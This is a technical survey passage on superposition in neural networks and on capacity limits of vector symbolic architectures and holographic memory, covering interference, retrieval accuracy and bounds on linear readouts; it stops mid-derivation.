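# Capacity and interference limits for computation carried out in superposition

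## Features, sparsity and interference

A neural network uses superposition when it represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions. The properties lie along overlapping directions, so reading one also picks up traces of the others, which is called interference. Computation in superposition is the harder task of computing new properties from existing ones while both sets share dimensions in this way. Interference limits how much a network can store, read and compute in superposition. These limits matter to researchers who want to know what a trained network is doing internally, and to anyone who hopes to catch unwanted behaviour by monitoring a network's internal activity.

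### Neurons, layers and feature directions

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Each neuron in a layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its own weights, adds the products and a constant (its bias), and puts the total through a simple fixed function. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, write this step for a whole layer as a = σ(Wx + b), where x is the incoming list, W is the table of weights, b is the list of biases and σ is the fixed function. A common choice of σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights and biases. A layer's outputs for a particular input are its activations.

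A list of d activations is also a vector, an arrow from the origin to a point in d-dimensional space, and d is its width. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) gives the width of the vectors that language models pass from layer to layer as 768 in the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 and 12,288 in its successor, GPT-3.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "there is a curve here". Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and wrote with the last in mind, which is roughly a property that a large enough network would represent with its own neuron. They think of a feature as a direction in activation space. The direction may lie along a single neuron's axis, but it often involves many neurons.

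Suppose feature i has the direction wᵢ, a vector of length one, and is present with strength fᵢ, which is zero when the feature is absent. The activation vector is then the sum f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … over all m features. The simplest way to get fᵢ back is a linear readout, the inner product of the activation vector with wᵢ (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up). A neuron in the next layer does exactly this when its weights match wᵢ. The result is

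reading of feature i = fᵢ + the sum, over every other feature j, of (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ

The second term is the interference, or cross-talk. The overlap wᵢ·wⱼ is 0 for perpendicular directions, 1 for identical ones and −1 for opposite ones. If all the directions are perpendicular, the interference is zero and the reading is exact. But d dimensions can contain at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so some directions must overlap when m exceeds d.

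### What sparsity buys

The overlap does little harm if the input is sparse, meaning that it activates only k of the m features, where k is much smaller than m.

The smallest example has two features and one dimension. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the first feature the direction +1 and the second −1, with each feature either 0 or 1, so the activation is f₁ − f₂. The ReLU of the activation recovers the first feature, and the ReLU of its negative recovers the second. Errors occur only when both features are on and cancel. If each is independently on for one input in a hundred, this happens on one input in 10,000. A layer that kept only the first feature and always output 0 for the second would be wrong on one input in a hundred. The ReLU is essential because in a purely linear readout, the second feature appears as a negative amount of the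 first, and the readout explains at best half of the variance in either feature, however rare they are.

Suppose three features share a plane, with directions w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2) and w₃ = (−½, −√3/2) set 120 degrees apart. Any two of these directions have a dot product of −½. If only the first feature is on, at strength 1, the activation vector is (1, 0) and the three linear readings are 1, −½ and −½. The ReLU sets the two negative readings to 0, so the output matches the feature values exactly. The same is true at any positive strength and for any of the three features, as long as the other two are off.

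| Strengths of the three features | Activation vector | Linear readings | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (½, √3/2) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 3, 2, 2 | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |

When two features are on, the ReLU identifies the right pair but halves their strengths. A better decoder could recover the strengths, because no other combination of one or two features produces the same activation vector. When all three are on equally, their directions sum to zero, so the activation vector is the same as for an empty input and, as Shi and colleagues point out, no decoder can tell the two inputs apart. The last row is worse, because a dense input produces a clean but wrong reading.

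### The superposition hypothesis

Many neurons in trained networks respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. Elhage and colleagues, from Anthropic and Harvard, investigated an explanation that others had already proposed, the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons by using nearly perpendicular directions. The network can tolerate the resulting interference because the features are rarely active together and because functions like the ReLU filter out small amounts of noise.

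"Toy Models of Superposition" tested superposition in networks small enough to inspect completely. Each network had to compress m synthetic features into d dimensions and then reconstruct them, with or without a ReLU at the output. One set of runs used 5 dimensions and 20 features of varying importance. When the features were dense, the ReLU network represented the five most important at right angles to each other and dropped the other fifteen. As the features became rarer, it began to represent more of them, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Larger runs with 400 features and 30 dimensions also produced triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. The networks without a ReLU never represented more features than they had dimensions. In the ReLU networks, a slightly negative bias pushes small positive interference below zero, where the ReLU removes it.

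This was the first unambiguous demonstration the team knew of, but it was in toy models. They suspected that some of the geometry was peculiar to their set-up, and thought it very unclear how much carries over to real networks. Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition either. If two features lie along the axes of two neurons and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, yet the directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition as overlap between feature directions where some decoder can still recover the features.

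### Random directions and the √(k/d) rule

Training picks the feature directions in a real network, and researchers rarely know them all, so they usually use random directions as a stand-in. Bandeira and colleagues give a short argument for how much two random unit vectors overlap. If we rotate the space so that the first vector lies along the first axis, the overlap is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates sum to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/d. The overlap is therefore about 1/√d in size, is as often negative as positive, and is exponentially unlikely to be much larger. For d = 1,000 it is about 0.03, which puts the two vectors within two degrees of perpendicular.

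Now let k features be active at strength 1 and read some other feature that is absent. The reading ought to be 0. What comes out is a sum of k overlaps, each about 1/√d in size and random in sign. Because the terms partly cancel, such a sum grows like √k and not like k, so the typical error is

√k × 1/√d = √(k/d)

With d = 1,000 and k = 10, the error is √0.01, or 0.1. A present feature has a readout of about 1 and an absent one about 0, so a threshold at ½ is five standard deviations from either. The same arithmetic underlies vector symbolic architectures, an older family of schemes that compute with long random vectors.

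The rule does not include the number of stored features, m, but m still matters because each feature read is another chance for error. Suppose the layer stores a million features and someone reads every one of them against the threshold of ½. With ten features active, the normal approximation gives about 0.3 false readings per input. With twenty active, the typical error rises only to 0.14, but the number of false readings rises to about 200 per input.

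The rule is also a typical-case guarantee: it holds with high probability for a randomly drawn set of active features. A worst-case guarantee has to cover every admissible set, which is much harder. Among 100,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, the ten most closely aligned with a given direction each overlap it by about 0.125. If the features for those ten are active together while the feature for the given direction is absent, the absent feature's readout is about 1.25, higher than that of a feature that is present. Because the directions are fixed after training, this error recurs whenever those ten features are active together.

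Feature directions in real models may not be random. Luisto measured the overlaps between the vectors that several language models use to represent words and word fragments at their input. In the smallest GPT-2, the average overlap is 0.27, whereas random vectors would average zero. Each of these vectors is probably a mixture of many features, so the figure does not measure the overlap between feature directions, but it is still a reason not to assume that those directions are random.

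### How many directions fit

A space can hold many more directions if they only have to be nearly orthogonal. According to *Blessing of dimensionality* (2018), Kainen and Kůrková discovered in 1993 that the number of directions with pairwise overlaps below a fixed tolerance ε can grow exponentially with the dimension d. These directions can be chosen at random. *Approximation with Random Bases* (2015) explains that each vector rules out only an exponentially small share of the space for the others, so one can draw a very large number of random vectors before two of them overlap by more than ε.

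The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984 leads to the same conclusion. In the version Luisto quotes, a linear map can take any N points into a space of slightly more than 8 ln N / ε² dimensions while preserving every squared distance between them to within a factor of 1 ± ε. Such a map sends the N perpendicular axes of an N-dimensional space to nearly perpendicular directions in a space whose dimension grows only with the logarithm of N.

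Exponential growth can start slowly, though. A direct count for random vectors guarantees about e^(dε²/4) directions in d dimensions at tolerance ε. In 1,000 dimensions, that is 6 billion directions at a tolerance of 0.3, 22,000 at 0.2, and only 12 at 0.1, fewer than the 1,000 the axes already provide. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma gives a still weaker guarantee. By Luisto's calculation, at a tolerance of 0.1 it guarantees more directions than there are axes only from about 30,000 dimensions, which exceeds every model width given in the survey. Actual packings hold many more directions than these guarantees. A numerical search fitted 8,000 directions into 768 dimensions with no overlap above 0.083.

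All these counts concern pairs of directions, but a network has to deal with sums of them. The three directions at 120 degrees are spread as evenly as a plane allows, yet they sum to zero. With the 6 billion directions that overlap by up to 0.3, ten active features could together give an absent feature a reading of 3. Pairwise separation does not by itself guarantee that the features can be recovered from a sum, nor does it establish whether a layer can compute with them as well as store them.

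### Storing, reading and computing

Shi and colleagues distinguish seven quantities that the literature calls "capacity." Treating storing, reading and computing as separate questions clears up most of the confusion.

Storage capacity is the number of features a layer can hold such that some procedure, however complex, could recover them. It depends on how sparse the features are and on numerical precision. With unlimited digits, a single number could encode arbitrarily many yes-or-no facts.

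Reading capacity is the number of features that one fixed, simple readout can recover to a stated accuracy. This is closer to how the network reads its own activations, because the next layer starts by taking weighted sums of them and cannot run a long search for their best explanation. A layer may therefore hold a good deal of information that the next layer cannot use.

Computing capacity is the number of new features a layer can produce from the ones it receives, with inputs and outputs both in superposition. For example, a layer might derive "this is a French contract" from "this text is in French" and "this text is a contract". A thousand features form 499,500 such pairs. The weights must specify which combinations to form, and interference enters once when the layer reads its inputs and again when something else reads its outputs. Shi and colleagues report that, for certain families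 of yes-or-no tasks, a fixed-depth network that can compute any task in the family needs more width than a layer that only stores the answers.

Computing capacity matters most to people who want to understand what a network is doing. If networks stored features in superposition but gave each computation its own neuron, a layer of d neurons could perform at most d computations, and an investigator could find them by examining one neuron at a time. If networks also compute in superposition, each computation is spread over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many computations. Examining neurons one at a time would then miss these computations, and there could be more than d of them. Elhage and colleagues trained a small circuit that computes absolute values this way, and they suggested that real networks may be "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". If they are right, investigators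 need to understand the larger network, whose size depends on how much interference its computations can tolerate.

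## Storage capacity of vector symbolic architectures and holographic memory

Engineers and cognitive scientists deliberately used superposition decades before anyone looked for it in trained networks. A vector symbolic architecture assigns each symbol a long random vector and combines these vectors with simple arithmetic, so one fixed-width vector can hold a set, a sequence or a record with named fields. Because the designer draws the vectors at random, the interference between them has known statistics, which the designer can use to calculate how many items a vector can hold before retrieval fails.

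### The operations

*A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel, 2020) describes eleven of these architectures, which differ mainly in the type of entries in their vectors and in how they bind vectors together.

The designer draws a random code vector for each of the m symbols, and these vectors together form the codebook. In one common scheme, each of the d entries is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Any two code vectors almost always have a small overlap. In 1,000 dimensions, the probability that two random directions overlap by more than 0.17 is at most one in a million, by a bound in *Vector Symbolic Policy Gradient* (2026).

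Bundling represents a set by adding the code vectors of its members. The sum has a large inner product with each member's vector and a small one with all other code vectors. It does not encode the role of each member, so USA + Dollar + Washington does not record that the dollar is the currency and Washington the capital.

Binding solves this by tying each value to a key. The bound vector should resemble neither the key nor the value, and the key should be enough to recover the value from it. The elementwise product meets both requirements when the vectors have entries of +1 and −1. Multiplying a value by the key's random signs scrambles it. Multiplying the result by the key again, which is called unbinding, restores the value because every entry of the key squares to 1.

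Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations, published in 1995, use Gaussian entries and bind by circular convolution. Entry j of the convolution of a and b is

cⱼ = the sum, over every i, of bᵢ aⱼ₋ᵢ

where the index wraps around from the start of the vector to its end. With three entries, this gives

- c₀ = a₀b₀ + a₂b₁ + a₁b₂
- c₁ = a₁b₀ + a₀b₁ + a₂b₂
- c₂ = a₂b₀ + a₁b₁ + a₀b₂

Each of the nine products of an entry of a with an entry of b appears exactly once. An earlier method by Paul Smolensky, the tensor product, kept these products separate in a 3 × 3 table. That allows exact retrieval, but for vectors of length d, the table has d² numbers after one binding and d³ after two. Convolution combines the products into d numbers, and the elementwise product keeps only the d products on the table's diagonal. *Recursive Binding on a Budget* (2026) describes such schemes as trading exactness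 for a fixed memory size.

Plate's scheme unbinds a convolution with circular correlation, a similar sum with the index running the other way. The result is the value plus a little noise, even when the vector holds only one pair. A Fourier transform turns convolution into elementwise multiplication, so a related scheme uses vectors of complex numbers with magnitude one. It binds by adding their angles and unbinds exactly by subtracting them.

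Once a vector holds several bound pairs, unbinding gives a noisy result in every scheme. Clean-up compares this result with each vector in the codebook and replaces it with the closest match. The next operation then starts from an exact code with no noise, but the code is for the wrong symbol if the match was wrong. The capacity figures below exclude the m × d numbers that make up the codebook.

### Three pairs in one vector

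Schlegel and colleagues illustrate the operations with an example from Pentti Kanerva, a founder of the field. A record of facts about the United States is the vector

R = Name∘USA + Currency∘Dollar + Capital∘Washington

where ∘ is the elementwise product. To look up the currency, we multiply R by the code for Currency, which leaves three terms. Clean-up then takes the inner product of the result with each code in the codebook. The table shows what each term contributes for two candidates, Dollar and Peso, if the codes have 1,000 entries of ±1. The noise figures are standard deviations.

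| Term after unbinding | What it is | Inner product with Dollar | Inner product with Peso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency∘Currency∘Dollar = Dollar | signal | 1,000 | 0 ± 32 |
| Currency∘Name∘USA | noise | 0 ± 32 | 0 ± 32 |
| Currency∘Capital∘Washington | noise | 0 ± 32 | 0 ± 32 |
| Total | | 1,000 ± 45 | 0 ± 55 |

Each noise term is a sum of 1,000 random signs, so its typical size is √1,000, or about 32. The sum of three such terms has a typical size of about 55, and the signal is 18 times as large. Clean-up will pick Dollar even from a codebook with millions of entries.

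Binding hardly changes the noise, because multiplying a random vector by random signs gives another random vector. Three bound pairs in a bundle therefore interfere with each other about as much as three unbound vectors, so the same analysis covers both.

### The chance of retrieving the right item

In *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017), Frady, Kleyko and Sommer derived the accuracy of this retrieval for a whole class of architectures. The journal version followed in 2018.

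Scale the code vectors to length one, so that the correct item has an average reading of 1 and every other item an average of 0. The noise on each reading is about √(k/d), as in the previous section. Now measure everything in units of this noise. The correct reading becomes a normal variable with mean

s = √(d/k)

and standard deviation 1, and each of the m − 1 wrong readings is a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The number s is the signal-to-noise ratio. Clean-up succeeds if the correct reading is higher than all the others, which has probability

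P(correct) = ∫ φ(h) [Φ(h + s)]^(m−1) dh

Here h is the deviation of the correct reading from its mean, so the correct reading is h + s. The standard normal density φ(h) weights each value of h by how likely it is. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ(h + s) is the chance that a given wrong item has a lower reading. It is raised to the power m − 1 because all m − 1 wrong items must have lower readings. If s is 0, the integral equals 1/m, the accuracy of a random guess.

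The integral has no closed form for m above 2, but Frady and colleagues give an approximation for the case where errors are rare. If ε is the tolerated chance of error for an item, retrieval needs s² ≈ 4 ln((m − 1)/2ε). Since s² is d/k, this means

k ≈ d / (4 ln((m − 1)/2ε))

With 1,000 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, the approximation gives a capacity of 23 items per vector for a codebook of 1,000, and 14 for a codebook of a million. Capacity is proportional to the number of dimensions, d, but falls only with the logarithm of the codebook size, because the chance that a given wrong item scores higher than the right one shrinks exponentially in d/k, where k is the number of items stored. The approximation somewhat underestimates capacity. Solving the integral numerically gives about 30 items for the smaller codebook.

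These figures are for single items. If each of 23 items has a 99% chance of correct retrieval and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all 23 right is about 79%.

The derivation requires that the entries of the code vectors be independent and identically distributed, and that binding preserve their mean, variance and independence. The result describes the typical case for randomly drawn codes and items. Under these conditions, the formula does not depend on the distribution of the entries when k is large, so Gaussian, ±1 and complex codes should perform alike. Frady and colleagues confirmed this by simulating each architecture as a recurrent network that multiplies its memory vector by a fixed matrix at every step and adds the code of the next symbol. The retrieval of random letter sequences closely followed the predicted curves.

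### Bits per neuron

An item count is hard to compare across codebooks, since naming one symbol out of a million conveys more than naming one out of ten. Frady and colleagues therefore also measured capacity in bits. An item retrieved with probability p from a codebook of m symbols conveys

p log₂(pm) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)m/(m − 1))

bits. This equals log₂ m when retrieval is perfect and 0 when it is no better than guessing. Multiplying by k and dividing by d gives the bits per neuron.

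Total capacity is proportional to the vector's dimension d, with a maximum of about half a bit per neuron. The maximum is nearly 0.4 bits per neuron with 27 symbols (the alphabet and a space) and exceeds 0.5 for large codebooks. Capacity is highest when a few items from a large codebook share the vector, but it declines slowly as items are added, staying between 0.3 and 0.5 bits per neuron over a wide range of loads. Plate's earlier approximation gave 0.11 to 0.15 bits per neuron because it was accurate only when errors are rare.

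For 27 symbols, the integral gives a peak at roughly one stored item for every seven dimensions. At that load, about three in ten of the retrieved symbols are wrong, so reliable retrieval requires storing fewer items per dimension.

Half a bit per neuron is also well below what the neurons could hold. Without superposition, binary neurons can store one bit each if every item has its own slot. The sum of just two ±1 vectors has an entropy of 1.5 bits per neuron, but ordinary retrieval recovers only about 0.5 bits.

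Better decoders can recover more of the stored information. In *Efficient Decoding of Compositional Structure in Holistic Representations*, Kleyko, Bybee and colleagues (2023) compared ten decoders on sequences stored in 500 dimensions. The simplest is the one described above, a single comparison with the codebook. Others cancel interference by guessing all the items, subtracting the guesses for every item but one from the vector, reading that item again with less noise, and repeating the process. If many guesses are wrong, the subtraction adds noise, so one variant subtracts one item at a time, starting with the most certain. The best results came from combining subtraction with methods from compressed sensing, which search for a sparse set of items that explains the whole vector.

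These combined decoders reached 1.40 bits per dimension with a codebook of 5 symbols, 1.34 with 15 and 1.26 with 100. The previous records for these codebook sizes were 1.20, 0.85 and 0.60. The combined decoders needed several orders of magnitude more arithmetic than the simple decoder. The half-bit figure is therefore a limit on reading with one pass of inner products, not on what the vector stores.

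### Measured capacities

Schlegel and colleagues tested the architectures under the same conditions. For each architecture, they drew a codebook of 1,000 random vectors, bundled k of them, with k from 2 to 50, and retrieved the k codebook vectors most similar to the bundle. They tried vector widths from 4 to 1,156 and averaged over ten repetitions. In a further experiment, they bundled k key–value pairs, and the system had to recover all 2k vectors by unbinding. The table gives the width at which some of the architectures reached 99% accuracy.

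| Entries and operations | 15 vectors | 15 key–value pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ±1, sum rounded back to ±1 | 790 | 780 |
| 0 or 1, majority vote | 750 | 750 |
| Gaussian, circular convolution (Plate) | 510 | 520 |
| ±1, integer sum | 470 | 490 |
| Complex numbers of length one | 330 | 340 |
| Sparse 0 or 1, binding by shifting segments | 320 | 410 |
| Sparse 0 or 1, binding by shifting the whole vector | 320 | 570 |

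For 15 pairs, the retrieval integral gives a width of about 500, close to the measurements for integer sums and for Plate's scheme. Rounding the sum to ±1 keeps each entry's sign but discards its magnitude. In theory, this raises the required width for large bundles by a factor of π/2, or about 1.57, and the measured factor is about 1.6. The advantage of the complex codes comes partly from counting each complex entry as one number, although it consists of two real numbers. Frady and colleagues count it as two and find no advantage. When Schlegel and colleagues held the bundle at ten vectors and enlarged the codebook, the required width grew with the logarithm of the codebook size in every architecture, as the formula predicts.

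A looser criterion gives larger capacities. Mirus, Stewart and Conradt (2020), in *Analyzing the Capacity of Distributed Vector Representations to Encode Spatial Information*, counted an item as present if its similarity to the bundle was above a fixed threshold. With a threshold of three standard deviations of the noise, vectors of Plate's type held roughly 25, 50 and 100 items at widths of 256, 512 and 1,024. With two standard deviations, they held about twice as many. The similarity between a stored item and a plain bundle of k items falls as 1/√k, because the bundle's length grows as √k. Alam, Oberle and colleagues (2024), in *A Walsh Hadamard Derived Linear Vector Symbolic Architecture*, show that the similarity between a retrieved vector and the original falls at the same rate in their own scheme. For vectors of width d, the similarity drops below a threshold of 3/√d once k exceeds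 d/9. At that point about half of the stored items fall below the threshold, so these capacities are upper limits for a usable memory.

Some practitioners assume far lower capacities. *Autonomous Learning with High-Dimensional Computing Architecture Similar to von Neumann's* (2025) assumes that a working memory of 10,000 dimensions holds up to ten vectors, partly by analogy with the limits of human short-term memory. That makes s about 32, which leaves room for several noisy operations before a clean-up.

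Recent work has mostly looked for better codes. In *Efficient Hyperdimensional Computing with Modular Composite Representations*, Angioli, Kymn and colleagues (2025) tested codes whose entries are one of 4, 8 or 16 evenly spaced points on a circle. To bundle codes, the system adds the corresponding entries as two-dimensional vectors and rounds each result to the nearest point. With 500 entries per vector and sequences of 10 to 400 symbols, these codes beat binary ones by an average of 25.5% in decoding accuracy. They also beat integer sums stored at 32 bits per entry, by 7.6%, because adding vectors in a plane preserves more information than adding numbers on a line. Full-precision complex codes were slightly more accurate but used 128 bits per entry, which gave them the lowest capacity per bit of memory.

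The scaling also holds in physical hardware. *Hypervectors from Optical Disorder* (2026) reports that codes generated by an optical device store more key–value pairs as their width d increases. A resonator network, which splits a bound vector into its factors, used these codes to search a number of three-factor combinations that grew as d^1.56. This number counts the possible answers to a query about a single product, so it does not mean that the number of items stored together grows faster than d.

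### Guarantees for sets

Simulations show typical behaviour at particular sizes. In *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang (2023) instead proved what width is sufficient to keep the chance of failure below a chosen δ. They analysed four architectures. Two use ±1 codes and bundle them as integer sums or as sums rounded to ±1. The other two, Bloom filters and counting Bloom filters, use sparse codes of 0 and 1. Each entry of a Bloom filter's bundle is 1 if any member has a 1 there, while a counting Bloom filter records how many members do.

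The table gives their results up to constant factors, with the error in any estimated size at most a fixed fraction of an element. The two sets share n elements. The smaller set has a other elements, and the larger has b.

| Architecture | Task | Sufficient width |
|---|---|---|
| Integer sum | Exact size of the intersection of two sets | (a + n)(b + n) log(1/δ) |
| Rounded sum | Is this symbol in a set of k? | k log(m/δ) |
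| Rounded sum | Is this key–value pair in a bundle of k? | k log(m/δ) |
| Bloom filter | Size of the intersection | (ab + n² + n + b) log(1/δ) |
| Counting Bloom filter | Size of the intersection | ab log(1/δ) |

The bounds for membership agree with Frady and colleagues' approximation that k can grow as d/log m. Comparing two bundles requires a much larger width. The inner product of two bundles of 100 elements each contains up to 10,000 noise terms, instead of the 100 in a membership test, so counting their common elements exactly takes a width that grows with the square of the set size. In a counting Bloom filter, only elements outside the intersection add to the required width.

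These are typical-case guarantees, for sets chosen without knowledge of the codes.

Clarkson and colleagues also found that a system must add all the vectors before rounding. Suppose it adds ten vectors one at a time and rounds to ±1 after each addition. Each new vector overwrites half of the remaining information about the first, so an entry of the final bundle agrees with the first vector with probability only 1/2 + 1/2¹⁰, or 50.1%. If the system adds all ten and rounds once, the probability is 62%.

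Gradual forgetting can be useful when items keep arriving. Frady and colleagues analysed networks that shrink the memory vector slightly at every step, which stops the noise from building up without limit. If a 10,000-dimensional vector is multiplied by 0.99 at each step, the newest item has a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 14 and the item from 100 steps earlier at least 5, however long the stream. Saturating neurons have much the same effect.

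### Associative memory, redundancy and sparse codes

These architectures descend partly from associative memories, which store patterns in the weights between neurons. Clarkson and colleagues trace these memories to models from the early 1970s, which John Hopfield reformulated in 1982. To store a pattern of d signs, a Hopfield network adds the product of each pair of neurons' signs to the weight between them. To recall the pattern, it starts from a damaged copy and repeatedly sets every neuron to the sign of its weighted input. Each input is the sum of a signal from the right pattern and cross-talk from all the others. Clarkson and colleagues prove that one such step restores a pattern from a fragment if the fragment's length exceeds a constant times n log d, where n is the number of stored patterns. So n can again grow about as d/log d. The network in effect performs clean-up without a separate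 codebook, but it needs d² weights.

The word "holographic" refers to how these memories spread information. Any fragment of a hologram contains a blurred version of the whole image, and any subset of the entries of a bundle contains a noisier version of the whole bundle. This redundancy protects against damage. According to *Hyperdimensional Computing Nanosystem* (2018), one can flip a third of the bits of a 10,000-bit code at random and still identify it. The formula of Frady and colleagues shows why. Flipping each bit with probability q changes the signal-to-noise ratio to

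s = (1 − 2q) √(d/(k + 2q))

With a single stored code and q = 1/3, s is still about 26. In a heavily loaded vector, the same damage divides s by 3, and restoring s requires a vector nine times as wide. A memory that gives each item its own slot lacks this protection, and a small amount of noise ruined such a memory in simulations by Frady and colleagues.

*A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021) cites work that improved decoding by deliberately storing the data redundantly. Averaging r copies with independent noise raises s by a factor of √r, the same factor as making a single vector r times as wide. This redundancy makes retrieval more accurate but does not increase the number of items stored per neuron.

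The effect of sparse codes on capacity depends on how the vectors are bundled. Frady and colleagues used ordinary addition, in which other items can push a member's reading up or down. They found that setting most entries of the code vectors to zero did not change capacity, because it reduced the signal and the noise equally. In the bundling test of Schlegel and colleagues, sparse codes needed the least width. Those sparse schemes used a logical OR, which can turn entries on but never off, so a member keeps all its ones. An error can occur only if the bundled vectors together cover all the ones of an absent item. At a width of 320, a code has about 18 ones and a bundle of 15 fills about 58% of the entries, so the chance of full coverage is about 1 in 19,000. The advantage of sparse codes shrinks when binding is added, as the table of measured widths shows.

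### From random codes to trained networks

If a layer's feature directions behave like random ones, a linear readout of its activations has the same additive noise, so s is again √(d/k).

A ReLU with a negative bias performs only part of clean-up. It removes small readings, but it acts on each feature separately, so it cannot compare a reading with the others, and it passes a noisy reading of 1.1 to the next layer without restoring it to 1. The layer's task is also harder. In the retrieval integral, exactly one of the m symbols is correct, and the system only has to find the highest reading, whereas a layer has to determine whether each feature is present. Frady and colleagues analyse this as detection, where a threshold trades misses against false alarms, and its accuracy can never exceed that of choosing the highest reading.

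A trained network learns its codes, which could in principle be better than random ones. Frady and colleagues tested this in a recurrent network of 1,000 neurons, using gradient descent to adjust both the code vectors and the readout. Performance rose only to the level of random codes, and very long training sometimes made it worse. But the inputs were uniformly random symbols, which had no structure for training to exploit. Real features differ in frequency and importance, and some rarely occur together. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues arranged their features in regular shapes that depended on such properties.

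Correlation can also increase interference, because overlaps of the same sign add up instead of partly cancelling. If ten active features each overlap a given direction by 0.05, the typical error is 0.16 with random signs but 0.5 if all the overlaps are positive. A readout that takes the overlaps into account can remove some of this error. Kleyko and colleagues found that correcting for the expected correlations between stored codes substantially improved simple decoding with a codebook of 5 symbols, though the benefit faded as the codebook grew to 100.

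Every item in the basic version of these memories has the same strength, whereas features in a network can be weakly active. A feature active at a fifth of the usual strength has a fifth of the usual signal-to-noise ratio. Since this ratio grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, reading that feature as reliably as the others would take 25 times as many dimensions.

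## What it costs to read features with a linear readout

In the random codes of the previous section, interference stays small as long as the width grows in proportion to the number of active features. Training can produce better directions than random ones, and we can also choose the readout vectors, but neither removes the interference. A readout that must work on every sparse input needs far more width than one that works on most of them.

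### A floor on average interference

Let feature j have the direction wⱼ, as before, but let the readout of feature i use a vector vᵢ that may differ from wᵢ. The reading is

reading of feature i = (vᵢ·wᵢ) fᵢ + the sum, over every other feature j, of (vᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ

The first term is the signal and the second is the interference. We scale each readout vector so that vᵢ·wᵢ = 1. Otherwise we could make the interference as small as we liked by shrinking vᵢ, but this would shrink the signal by the same factor.

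The numbers vᵢ·wⱼ form an m × m matrix M with ones on its diagonal, so its trace, the sum of the diagonal, is m. Its rank is at most d, because M is the product of an m × d matrix and a d × m matrix.

Suppose first that vᵢ = wᵢ. Then M is symmetric, and its eigenvalues sum to the trace, m. At most d of them are nonzero, so the sum of their squares is smallest when d eigenvalues equal m/d each, which gives m²/d. This sum also equals the sum of all the squared entries of M. The diagonal accounts for m of it, which leaves at least m²/d − m for the m(m − 1) entries off the diagonal. Dividing gives

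mean-square interference ≥ (m − d) / (d(m − 1))

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, prove the same bound for any readout vectors, using singular values instead of eigenvalues. They call this bound the rank–trace floor, and it is one of the Welch bounds.

The three directions at 120 degrees meet the floor exactly, since the floor for m = 3 and d = 2 is ¼ and their overlap of −½ squares to ¼. For a million features in 1,000 dimensions, the floor is just under 1/1,000, or a typical overlap of 0.032. Random directions already achieve this, so when m is much larger than d, training can barely reduce the average interference below that of a random code.

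A code can also reach the floor and still be useless. Borobia and colleagues give the example of a layer that assigns two features to each of its d axes. Each feature has an overlap of 1 with the other feature on its axis and 0 with the remaining 2d − 2, so the mean squared overlap is 1/(2d − 1), exactly the floor for m = 2d. But no decoder can distinguish two features that share an axis.

Features can be easy to detect despite this floor. Shi and colleagues show that if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the best linear readout explains on average at most d/m of their variance, which is 0.1% for a million features in 1,000 dimensions. Yet with ten features active, a threshold of ½ separates present features from absent ones, as before. Each feature is present on only one input in 100,000, so its variance across all inputs is tiny compared with the noise variance. But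 when the feature is present, its reading rises by ten times the typical noise.

### Linear representation and linear accessibility

The floor is an average over pairs of features, but a layer has to handle k active features at once. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) derives the width this requires. It first distinguishes two properties that researchers often treat as one. Features have a linear representation if the activation vector is a sum of feature directions weighted by the feature values. They are linearly accessible if a fixed linear readout can also recover each value.

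If the features only need a linear representation, the decoder can be any algorithm. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, covers this case. Results from 2006 by Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao, David Donoho and others imply that, with suitably chosen directions, a width of order k log(m/k) is enough to recover every k-sparse input exactly. Among all the lists of feature values that would produce the observed activations, the decoder picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. It estimates all the features jointly, whereas a linear readout estimates each one separately.

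For linear accessibility, Garg and colleagues required one set of directions and one set of readout vectors to work for every input with at most k active features and strengths between −1 and 1. Every reading had to be within ε of the true value. They proved that

- a width of order k² log m / ε² is sufficient, and
- for a fixed ε below ½, a width of order (k² / log k) log(m/k) is necessary.

The lower bound also requires m to be larger than 5k³/ε², which is 20,000 features for k = 10 and ε = ½. Shi and colleagues state the bound only for k up to order log m, the range that most interested Garg and colleagues.

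For a fixed number k of simultaneously active features, the number of readable features still grows exponentially with the width, which supports the superposition hypothesis. But the growth depends heavily on k. At GPT-3's width of 12,288 and ε = ½, the explicit constants in the proof guarantee about 20 trillion readable features when k = 5, but only about 2,200 when k = 10, which is fewer than the number of dimensions.

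### Why the width grows as k²

The proof that order k² suffices uses random directions whose entries are ±1/√d, with vᵢ = wᵢ. The overlap of two such directions is an average of d random signs, and it exceeds a level μ with probability at most 2e^(−dμ²/2). There are about m²/2 pairs, so with

d = (2/μ²)(2 ln m + ln(1/δ))

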